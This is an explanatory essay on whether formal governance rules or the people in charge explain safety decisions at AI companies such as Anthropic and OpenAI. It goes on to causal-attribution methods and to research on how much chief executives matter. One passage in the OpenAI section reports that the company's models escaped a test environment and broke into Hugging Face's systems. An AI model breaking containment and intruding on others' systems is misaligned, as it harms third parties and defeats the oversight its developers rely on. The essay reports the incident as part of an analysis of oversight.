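# Do Rules or People Explain AI Companies' Safety Decisions? The Evidence and Its Limits

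## Who decides on safety at the leading AI companies

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their competitors include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company sometimes has to weigh speed, revenue or capability against a risk of harm. Any such choice is a safety decision, even if the company decides to accept the risk.

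In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the post four days later. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted pressure from the US Department of War (the Pentagon) in a dispute that reached the courts. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Some observers attribute decisions like these to governance design, meaning the formal rules on who may decide, veto, appoint and dismiss. Others attribute them to personnel, the particular people who hold the posts. Judging between these explanations requires knowing the rules, which are hard to find out for some of these companies.

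### Boards, benefit corporations and share classes

Stockholders own a company but rarely run it. They elect a board of directors, which sets the broad strategy and hires and fires the senior executives, who run the company day to day. As jeanne-s (2026) explains in a guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, directors of an ordinary for-profit company have a legal duty to act in its best interest, which in practice means profit for the stockholders, and stockholders can sue a board that obviously sacrifices their money.

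A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose (and, in Delaware, against the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects). This structure permits caution much more than it requires it. A board that holds back a profitable model on safety grounds has a legal defense against an angry investor, but so does a board that releases a risky model, provided it can point to some plausible weighing of the interests. Members of the public can't sue over the purpose. According to jeanne-s, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can do that, and they would have to prove that the directors had effectively ignored one of the interests or struck a balance no rational person would strike. The legal form therefore allows directors to act on conviction, a readiness to choose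 caution even at a sacrifice when no rule compels it, but requires rather little of directors who lack it.

Share classes determine who elects the board. A company can issue several classes of stock with different votes and economic rights. If a founder owns 10 of 100 shares, and each of those carries ten votes while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, a majority, with a tenth of the economic stake. Such arrangements are common in technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter: of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

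### Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a preliminary prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares, and on 19 November it became a publicly traded company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock:

- Class A is what the public buys. Each share has one vote.
- Class N has the same economic rights and no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders are mostly business partners, among them Amazon and Google.
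- Class T is a single share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds it, and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class F is also a single share. A company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds it, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It has votes on a few limited matters.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise and no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 one seat was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs,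 a Harvard physicist.

The trust's single Class T share fills four of the seven board seats. The founders' single Class F share decides nearly everything else on which stockholders vote, including the other three seats, because all the remaining stockholders together hold only 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of one vote, because the founders have no vote on the trust's seats and the trust has none on general matters. Public investors can't normally elect any directors. Their votes can affect the result only if a majority of the founders can't agree, in which case the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes.

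The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. If so, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, and they would still hold 50.1% of the votes after doing so.

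It is less clear how any of this affects decisions to release or withhold a model. Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. A Wall Street Journal article from four days before the filing, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust can block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. The two accounts may be compatible. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's charter as of early October and found that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Loops suggests that this presumably lets the trust act through its directors. If so, the trust has advance notice and can replace the people who decide, which is much weaker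 than having its own veto.

Nor does the board clearly have to approve a release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. The board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters article that ran as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

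For several months of 2026, the trust had a majority of the board's seats but not of its sitting directors. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May, and in October one of the trust's four seats was still empty. By loops's count, that left three directors elected by the trust (Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings) and three who were not: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if the board had split along those lines over a safety decision, Dario Amodei would have decided it, as long as he had no conflict of interest in the vote.

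Stockholders have had a way to override the trust since its creation, though Anthropic has published only part of the terms. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders, meaning some fraction well above half, could act against the trust. Anthropic's own wording, which jeanne-s quotes, was that "sufficiently large supermajorities" could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required fraction was to grow over time because the need for commitment was expected to increase as the technology became more powerful. loops found no such override in the 2026 pre-offering charter, which allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's own consent plus supermajorities of several share classes. Any way to dismantle the trust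 without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public as of October.

The prospectus also gives employees a check on the trust. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that one of the trust's four directors has a special "designated" status. When the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors there, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one. So it seems the trust can fill three of the seven board seats on its own, but needs the support of either the committee or the employees to fill the fourth, which gives it a majority. This is probably the basis for Mowshowitz's conclusion,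 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that other changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties, but doesn't give the fractions.

The founders' Class F shares disappear once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, whereas the trust's Class T shares have no expiry date. The public's Class A shares would then presumably decide the three seats that the founders used to fill, and the trust would keep its four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. This doesn't reassure him, because he thinks its members make it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Reuters adds that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up in any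 one year, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder.

Until then, the people and the rules at Anthropic are hard to separate. The founders set up the trust and helped select its first members, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence.

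### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary so that it could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and kept the nonprofit's board in control. According to jeanne-s, the cap was up to $100 for every $1 invested. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, the company's term for largely self-directing AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under this arrangement, which was in force in November 2023, the board could replace the chief executive without asking investors.

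In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates a model's risks and makes recommendations to leadership, while the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the safety concerns are resolved.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after outside pressure. It negotiated the final version with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, and completed it in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation.

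Ordinarily a 26% holder can lose any vote on the board. The foundation keeps control through a special class of stock (confusingly also called Class N, though it has nothing in common with Anthropic's). The legal scholar Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that oversight by a nonprofit with a minority stake is unusual. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms, of which these bear most directly on safety:

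- The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it has the power to remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
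- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, or to any amendment that would take away its right to appoint directors.

On paper, OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors balance the public purpose against profit, including in safety decisions, while OpenAI's may not consider profit at all when the issue is safety. How much this constrains OpenAI's directors depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not publicly said how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the contract language.

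The chief executive still normally decides. Under OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the committee can step in. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Because Kolter described no pushback, his testimony also gives little evidence of what would happen if the company resisted.

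The group worries more about whether the committee can use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures that led up to the break-in. The committee can halt releases, but that does little about dangers that arise in testing. It also has wider authority over model development, but it can use that authority only if someone tells it what is going on.

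The foundation's independence from the company is also in question. When the group published its criticism in September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions, which include having, within a year, at least two foundation directors who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed that month, appears to be the second. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

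### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have nothing comparable that the public can inspect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives OpenAI and Anthropic several paragraphs each in its survey of company structures. It gives Google DeepMind and Meta one line each, describing both as for-profit companies and DeepMind as part of Google. Without special rules, the parent company's board hires the chief executive and management decides what to release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is one of the founders whose share structures Lichtenberg sees as models for Anthropic's.

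Elon Musk's xAI briefly had a public purpose in its charter. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit, became a benefit corporation the next month, and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The institute notes that a year later xAI was still telling a court it was a benefit corporation. By June 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owned xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

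The table sets the formal powers side by side, as they stood in late 2026.

| Company | Who appoints and dismisses | Who can stop a release | Known use of these powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to the committee and staff check; the founders' company decides the other three; the board can replace the chief executive | Management, under the board's oversight; no explicit rule on the final say; the trust only through its directors | The trust has elected directors; no known case of it removing one or stopping a release |
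| OpenAI | The foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors; the company's board can replace the chief executive | The chief executive or a delegate decides; the foundation's safety committee can halt | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, under the old structure, and he returned; the committee formally requested two delays, by Kolter's account |
| Google DeepMind | Google, as owner | Management; no separate veto in the Future of Life Institute's survey | None known |
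| Meta | Stockholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive | Management; no separate veto in the survey | None known |
| xAI | SpaceX, as owner | Management; no separate veto in the survey | None known |

### Formal and informal power

The table lists only formal power, which is what a charter, a class of stock or a contract entitles someone to do. Someone has informal power if they can change a decision without that entitlement, usually because the company can't easily do without what they provide. Both kinds narrow a decision-maker's discretion, the range of choices that rules, rivals, investors and the state leave open.

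Staff have the most obvious informal power, since they can leave. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the authority to do, but an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors reversed the dismissal within days. Most of the directors who had voted for it then left the board. Anthropic has since formalized a little of this power by giving employees a vote on the trust's designated director.

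Investors can attach conditions to money a company hasn't received yet. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered OpenAI $30 billion and, as jeanne-s recounts, threatened to cut the sum to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed its caps on profit. OpenAI removed them, so SoftBank got the change without needing a vote on the company's charter.

Suppliers of computing matter because a company can't train or run large models without them, and some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also part-owners and lenders. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November. Google put in about $10 billion in cash, and a further $10 billion in financing remained on offer, subject to conditions. Google's Class N stock carries no votes, so it has almost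 no formal power over Anthropic, but that is a poor guide to how carefully Anthropic's executives would listen to it. Anthropic also depends on a competitor, xAI, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). The two have a contract, apparently for computing capacity, that either side can end on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Neither source describes a supplier using its position to influence a safety decision.

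Governments hold both kinds of power. In jeanne-s's reading, the attorneys general could not simply forbid OpenAI's restructuring, but they had enough legal leverage to extract the conditions in the memorandum. Those conditions are now formal rules. The Department of War had a different sort of leverage over Anthropic, which the company appears to have resisted. jeanne-s looked for signs that the trust had taken part in that decision, found no mention of it in Anthropic's official statements, and concluded that from the outside Dario Amodei seemed to have decided. Directors elected by the trust can help to replace a chief executive, so the further suggestion that the trust may be structurally helpless in such a case goes too far. The trust's absence from the statements doesn't settle much either way, since trustees who agreed with Amodei would have had no more reason to appear in them than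 trustees who had not been consulted.

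## What it means to credit a decision to rules or to people

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and declare the company a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop this condition, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026).

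That account attributes the refusal to Amodei's conviction. But an earlier article in Fortune (2026) mentioned outside commentators' speculation that some of Anthropic's staff would resign if the company gave in. A chief executive without strong convictions might also have refused, to keep those employees. A lawyer could add that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors were free to accept the loss. These explanations could all be true. Anyone judging between them first has to say what they are comparing the decision with.

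### Two comparisons

The effect of governance on a decision is how the decision would have differed if the same people had worked under other rules. The effect of personnel is how it would have differed with other people under the same rules. Both effects depend on a counterfactual, a situation that never occurred, so nobody can observe them directly.

Both definitions leave the alternative open, and the choice of alternative matters a lot. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Their example is a patient who took 80 mg a day for three years. We could ask whether she developed diabetes because she took 80 mg rather than 40 mg, or because she took it for three years rather than two. Each question compares what happened with a different alternative,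 and the answers can differ.

In the same way, Anthropic "without its trust" might be a company whose stockholders elect the whole board, or one whose trustees can veto decisions themselves. A different chief executive might have been another co-founder, who would quite likely also have refused the Pentagon, or a newcomer from a defense contractor, who might not have. The effect of personnel could be close to zero when the comparison is with the co-founder and very large when it is with the newcomer.

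### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model almost ready for release when a safety test gives a worrying but ambiguous result. The cautious decision is to delay. The company's leader is either committed, meaning willing to give something up for caution, or uncommitted. Its board is either strong, meaning independent and able to stop a release, or weak. The table gives invented probabilities that the company delays.

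| | Strong board | Weak board | Effect of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed leader | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Uncommitted leader | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the leader | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

A strong board raises the chance of a delay by 0.2 if the leader is committed and by 0.3 if not. A committed leader raises the chance of a delay by 0.4 under a strong board and by 0.5 under a weak one. So the questions of how much the rules matter and how much the leader matters each have two correct answers, depending on the other factor.

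Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of a rule depends on who holds the post, and vice versa. Here it is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, or equivalently 0.4 − 0.5 using the leader's two effects. It is negative because a strong board adds less when the leader would probably have delayed anyway, so the board and the leader partly substitute for each other.

Real rules could easily have a positive interaction instead. Benefit-corporation status permits caution without requiring it, so it makes a difference only if the people in charge want to be cautious. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for the company. Twitter was an ordinary corporation, and his offer was so high that they would have breached their duties by refusing it. The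 directors of a benefit corporation could have taken other considerations into account. But directors with no objection to Musk would have sold under either legal form.

In the example, a permission might raise the chance of a delay from 0.6 to 0.8 under a committed leader and leave it at 0.1 under an uncommitted one, which would make the interaction +0.2. A veto held by outsiders, such as OpenAI's safety committee, should look more like the table, because it makes the most difference when the leader wants to go ahead. That assumes the outsiders are willing to use it. If the veto goes to people the leader can count on to agree, it will make little difference under any leader.

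### Dividing up the difference

People often want a single figure, such as the percentage of a company's caution that is due to its rules. In the example, a company with both a committed leader and a strong board has a 0.8 probability of delaying, compared with 0.1 for a company with neither. They might ask how much of that 0.7 difference comes from the board.

If the company with neither first gets a strong board, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A committed leader then raises it to 0.8, so the board has contributed 0.3 of the 0.7 increase, or 43%. If the leader comes first, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the board adds the remaining 0.2, or only 29%. Changing only the order reduces the share credited to rules by a third.

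Analysts in other fields have this problem too. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) covers forecasts that change between two runs because several inputs changed. Replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole change, but the order of replacement can materially alter how much is attributed to each input.

A common remedy is to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. With two causes there are only two orders, so the board gets (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 and the leader gets (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45. The shares are now 36% for the rules and 64% for the leader. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) derives a formula of this kind for the two-cause case.

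Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the method to explain changes in statistical distributions and list the four conditions that make the split "fair":

- The contributions add up to the whole difference.
- Two causes that always contribute equally get equal amounts.
- A cause that never changes anything gets zero.
- If an outcome is the sum of two others, each cause's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two.

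Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. They are reasonable conditions for bookkeeping, though none of them concerns how anything at the company happened.

Someone who is designing a company, and thinks its future leaders are equally likely to be committed or uncommitted, should expect a strong board to raise the chance of a delay by 0.25. If they are 90% sure the leader will be committed, they should expect an increase of 0.21. But no company with a known leader would see an increase of 0.25, because the increase is 0.2 with a committed leader and 0.3 with an uncommitted one.

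The average also doesn't show how the board's effect depends on the leader. If the two middle probabilities were instead 0.55 for a committed leader with a weak board and 0.35 for an uncommitted leader with a strong board, a strong board would raise the probability of delay by exactly 0.25 under either leader, and a committed leader would raise it by exactly 0.45 under either board. The Shapley split would be the same as before, but the board would no longer have a larger effect under an uncommitted leader. The 36% is also not the chance that the rules caused a particular delay, which requires a different calculation.

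### One decision and the average over many

Everything so far has concerned how often, on average, companies of a certain kind would delay. People who argue about the Pentagon refusal want to know what caused one decision. Dawid and Musio call the average question "effects of causes" and the single-case question "causes of effects". The Lipitor court treated the two separately, asking whether the drug could cause diabetes at all and whether it had done so in the individual plaintiffs. It accepted that the drug might cause diabetes at the 80 mg dose, but found no proof that the drug had caused the disease in the two women whose cases the court examined closely.

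For a single case, courts sometimes use the "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Averages narrow the possible answers but don't determine which one is right. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies with committed leaders would delay if they had strong boards, and 60 would if they had weak ones. If a strong board never makes a company less cautious, then 60 of the 80 would have delayed anyway, and the board made the difference at the other 20, or 25% of the delays.

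But a strong board might sometimes prevent a delay, for example if its directors talk a nervous chief executive out of one. In the most extreme case, all 40 companies that would have released under a weak board delay under a strong one, while 20 that would have delayed now release. The total number of delays is still 80, but the board made the difference in 40 of them. So if one of these companies has a strong board and delays, the chance that it would have released under a weak board is between 25% and 50%.

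Dawid and Musio give the general formula. Without further information, the lower limit is 1 minus the probability of a delay without the cause divided by the probability of a delay with it (1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25). The upper limit is the probability of no delay without the cause divided by the probability of a delay with it (0.4/0.8 = 0.5). The chance that the delay depended on the board is therefore between 25% and 50%. By the same formula, the chance that it depended on the committed leader is between 50% and 75%. A civil court that wanted the more probable explanation would reject the board as the cause and find the leader a borderline case.

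More data of the same sort would not close these gaps. The example already assumes that the four probabilities are known exactly, and the ranges are still 25 percentage points wide. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on average effects leave some uncertainty about the cause of an individual case. Detailed evidence about how the decision came about can reduce that uncertainty.

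### When either cause would have been enough

The "but for" test gives a strange result if two causes were each sufficient. Suppose Amodei would have refused the Pentagon on principle even if no employee had cared, and that the prospect of resignations would have made any chief executive refuse. Either his conviction or the pressure from staff would then have been enough without the other, so the test implies that neither caused the refusal. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

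We also can't tell from the averages how common it is. If we assume that neither a committed leader nor a strong board ever makes a company less cautious, both columns of this table fit the four probabilities in the example exactly.

| When the company would delay | Companies out of 100, first possibility | Companies out of 100, second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Always, with any leader and board | 10 | 10 |
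| With either a committed leader or a strong board | 10 | 30 |
| Only with a committed leader | 40 | 20 |
| Only with a strong board | 20 | 0 |
| Only with both | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 20 |

Of the 80 delays at companies with both a committed leader and a strong board, 10 are overdetermined (either cause alone would have been enough) if the first column is right, and 30 are if the second is. The number can't be lower than 10, because an interaction of −0.1 means that, among 100 companies, those where either cause is enough outnumber those that need both by ten. So wherever good rules and committed people partly substitute for each other, some decisions can be credited to both.

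Theorists have tried to find definitions of cause that handle this. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes a proposal by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who counted something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the result, even if another set would also have been enough. On that definition, both Amodei's conviction and the pressure from staff could be causes of the refusal. That seems closer to ordinary usage, but it doesn't rank the two causes. Dawid and Musio leave cases with several competing causes out of their analysis because they think such cases are not yet well enough understood.

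It helps to report overdetermination as a separate finding. If the staff would have forced the same choice anyway, it would be misleading to say that Amodei's conviction made no difference, because it might decide a later case in which the staff are divided. A decision that two safeguards would each have produced is also more robust than one that depended on a single person.

### The selection problem

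In the Lipitor case, Dawid and Musio's basic limits depend on the strong assumption that a patient's choice to take the drug is unrelated to how she would respond to it. The equivalent assumption for AI companies is that a company's choice of rules is unrelated to how it would behave without them. This is plainly false because of the selection problem: the people whose influence is in question also chose the rules, so rules and people vary together.

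*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) links the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety. Those concerns presumably affect the founders' decisions as well as the companies' charters. *Time* reports that Altman helped design the structure that allowed OpenAI's board to dismiss him, and that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he worked there.

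Extending the example to 100 companies shows how badly this can mislead. Half have committed founders, half have uncommitted ones, and all the founders stay on as leaders. Strong boards are set up by 45 of the committed founders and 5 of the uncommitted ones, and the rest set up weak boards. On average, the companies with strong boards will delay 76% of the time and those with weak boards 15% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the founders would conclude that a strong board raises the chance of delay by 61 percentage points. Its real effect is 20 or 30 points, and the rest is the founders' own influence.

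With only a handful of companies, the problem may be worse, because there may be no mixed cases. If every committed founder sets up a strong board and nobody else does, the observer sees only the 0.8 and the 0.1, and no statistical method can recover the other two numbers.

Rules also influence who works at a company. The directors they put on the board pick the executives, who, as Anthropic notes, hire the employees. Staff also choose among companies. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's safety promises had attracted at least some of the staff whose possible resignations may have stiffened its position against the Pentagon.

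At Anthropic, rules and people are hard to separate even hypothetically. Its prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL, and their special voting power lapses once most of them have left. One can imagine a different chief executive under the same rules, but replacing all the founders would end that voting power and so change the rules too.

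The political scientist Przeworski takes this worry to its limit in *The Last Instance*, a discussion of whether institutions cause economic development. If existing conditions shape institutions strongly enough, he argues, institutions have no effect of their own and only pass on the effects of those conditions. He compares institutions to the rules of basketball. The rules treat everyone equally, but a team of seven-foot players will beat a team of five-foot players. Lowering one basket would even things up, but the tall players decide the rules and won't agree to it.

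This applies only partly to AI companies, because rules can outlast the intentions of the people who wrote them. Altman helped design OpenAI's structure, but presumably not so that a board could dismiss him, and Amodei's charter stayed at OpenAI after he left. But Przeworski also argues that institutions last only if they reflect the real distribution of power, and Altman's return within days fits that fairly well. Przeworski concludes that it is a mistake to ask which cause is primary when each shapes the other, and that we can at most hope to measure the effects in both directions.

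### Which path a question is about

There are several paths from a founder to a safety decision. The founder can simply make the decision. The founder can also write rules, which then constrain whoever makes it. And the rules influence whom the company hires, and the people it hires influence the decision. Different questions take in different paths:

- *Would another leader have decided differently last week?* This is about the direct path from leader to decision, with the rules and the staff as they are.
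- *How much did it matter that this founder started the company?* This takes in every path, including the ones through the rules and hiring.
- *What would a new veto do to next month's release?* This is about the path from rules to decision with the present staff.
- *What would the veto do over ten years?* This adds the path from rules through hiring.

The difference can be large. Among the 100 imaginary companies, those with committed founders delay 78% of the time and the others 13%, so a committed founder raises the chance of delay by 65 percentage points. If the board stays the same, the increase is only 40 or 50 points. The rest of the effect comes through the board that the founder chose. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the same difficulty in research on the causes of stroke. A better diet can prevent strokes both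 directly and by lowering blood pressure. The usual way of calculating how much each risk factor contributes leaves out the effects that risk factors have on one another, and can give biased results.

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Anthropic's caution comes from its founders or its trust, because one of them may count the trust as part of what the founders did.

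### Whether the split means anything

Some scholars think that dividing credit between interacting causes is a confusion. Lewontin (2006) argues this about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he writes, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. *The causal pie model* illustrates the same point with the lights in a house, which need a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. The lights go out if any of these is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

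For single decisions this is hard to dispute. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006), biologists widely accept that it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for a trait in one individual, though one of them may well account for more of the variation across a population. Lewontin distrusts the population figures too, because they depend on which cases are in the population. If every AI company had a committed leader, all the systematic variation in caution would come from differences between their boards, and a study might report that rules explain everything. If every company instead had a strong board, leaders would explain everything, even though the probabilities in the example would be the same in both scenarios.

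This is a good argument against percentages, including the 36% and 64% above, but it doesn't apply to the contrasts. Lewontin himself proposes studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The table of four probabilities does the same for each combination of leader and board.

People making decisions need the individual entries. A board choosing a chief executive usually can't rewrite the charter at the same time, so it needs to know what a committed leader would add under the existing charter. Someone designing a company needs to know what a strong board would add under each kind of leader the company might one day have. The board's effect matters more to a committed founder than it first appears. A strong board adds only 0.2 while the founder is in charge, and may well be a nuisance, but it adds 0.3 if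 an uncommitted successor takes over, and by then the founder may no longer be able to create one.

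## Large studies of leaders and boards outside AI

The probabilities in the worked example were invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones from five AI companies. But thousands of ordinary companies have changed their chief executives, and most countries have changed their leaders. Economists and management researchers have used these changes to estimate how much leaders matter and, less often, how much boards do. Nearly all of this research is about profit, investment or economic growth. It gives a fairly loose starting expectation for AI companies.

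### Profit and the chief executive

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first large study in 1972. It covered 13 industries over 20 years, or 3,340 firm-years (one company's results for one year), according to Quigley and Hambrick's *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (2015).

Their method first removes the variation in companies' results associated with the calendar year, because recessions hurt almost everyone, and then the variation associated with the industry and the particular company. The last step measures how much of the remaining variation is associated with the chief executive, which researchers call the "CEO effect". If a company's profits rise above their usual level when a new chief executive arrives and fall back when she leaves, the method attributes the difference to her. In a typical later study of US companies, the year accounted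 for 4% of the variation in return on assets (profit divided by assets), the industry for 12%, the company for 19% and the chief executive for 13%, leaving 52% unexplained.

Many scholars cited the 1972 study as the main evidence that circumstances leave leaders little influence. Thomas (1988) argued that it and its successors consistently showed the opposite. The disagreement is partly about whether a figure like 13% is large. The data were also a problem, because American companies rarely used the title of chief executive before the mid-1970s. Lieberson and O'Connor instead recorded a new leader whenever the president or the chairman changed, so they must often have been wrong about who was in charge.

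The CEO effect also varies by industry and period. In the 1972 study it was larger in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. Using more than 18,000 firm-years of data, Quigley and Hambrick found that chief executives accounted for 4.1% of the variation in profit margins in 1950–1969 and 16.2% in 1990–2009. Between those periods, the industry's share fell from 38.7% to 3.7%. As Lewontin argued about genes, a share of variation describes one population at one time.

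### How much chance can produce

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza tested how large the CEO effect would look if chief executives had no effect. He kept the records of who had run which company and when, but replaced every company's return on assets with a random number. According to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), the real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7%, and the random data gave 13.3% on average. After allowing for a margin of error, Fitza concluded that only 3.9 percentage points could be clearly distinguished from chance.

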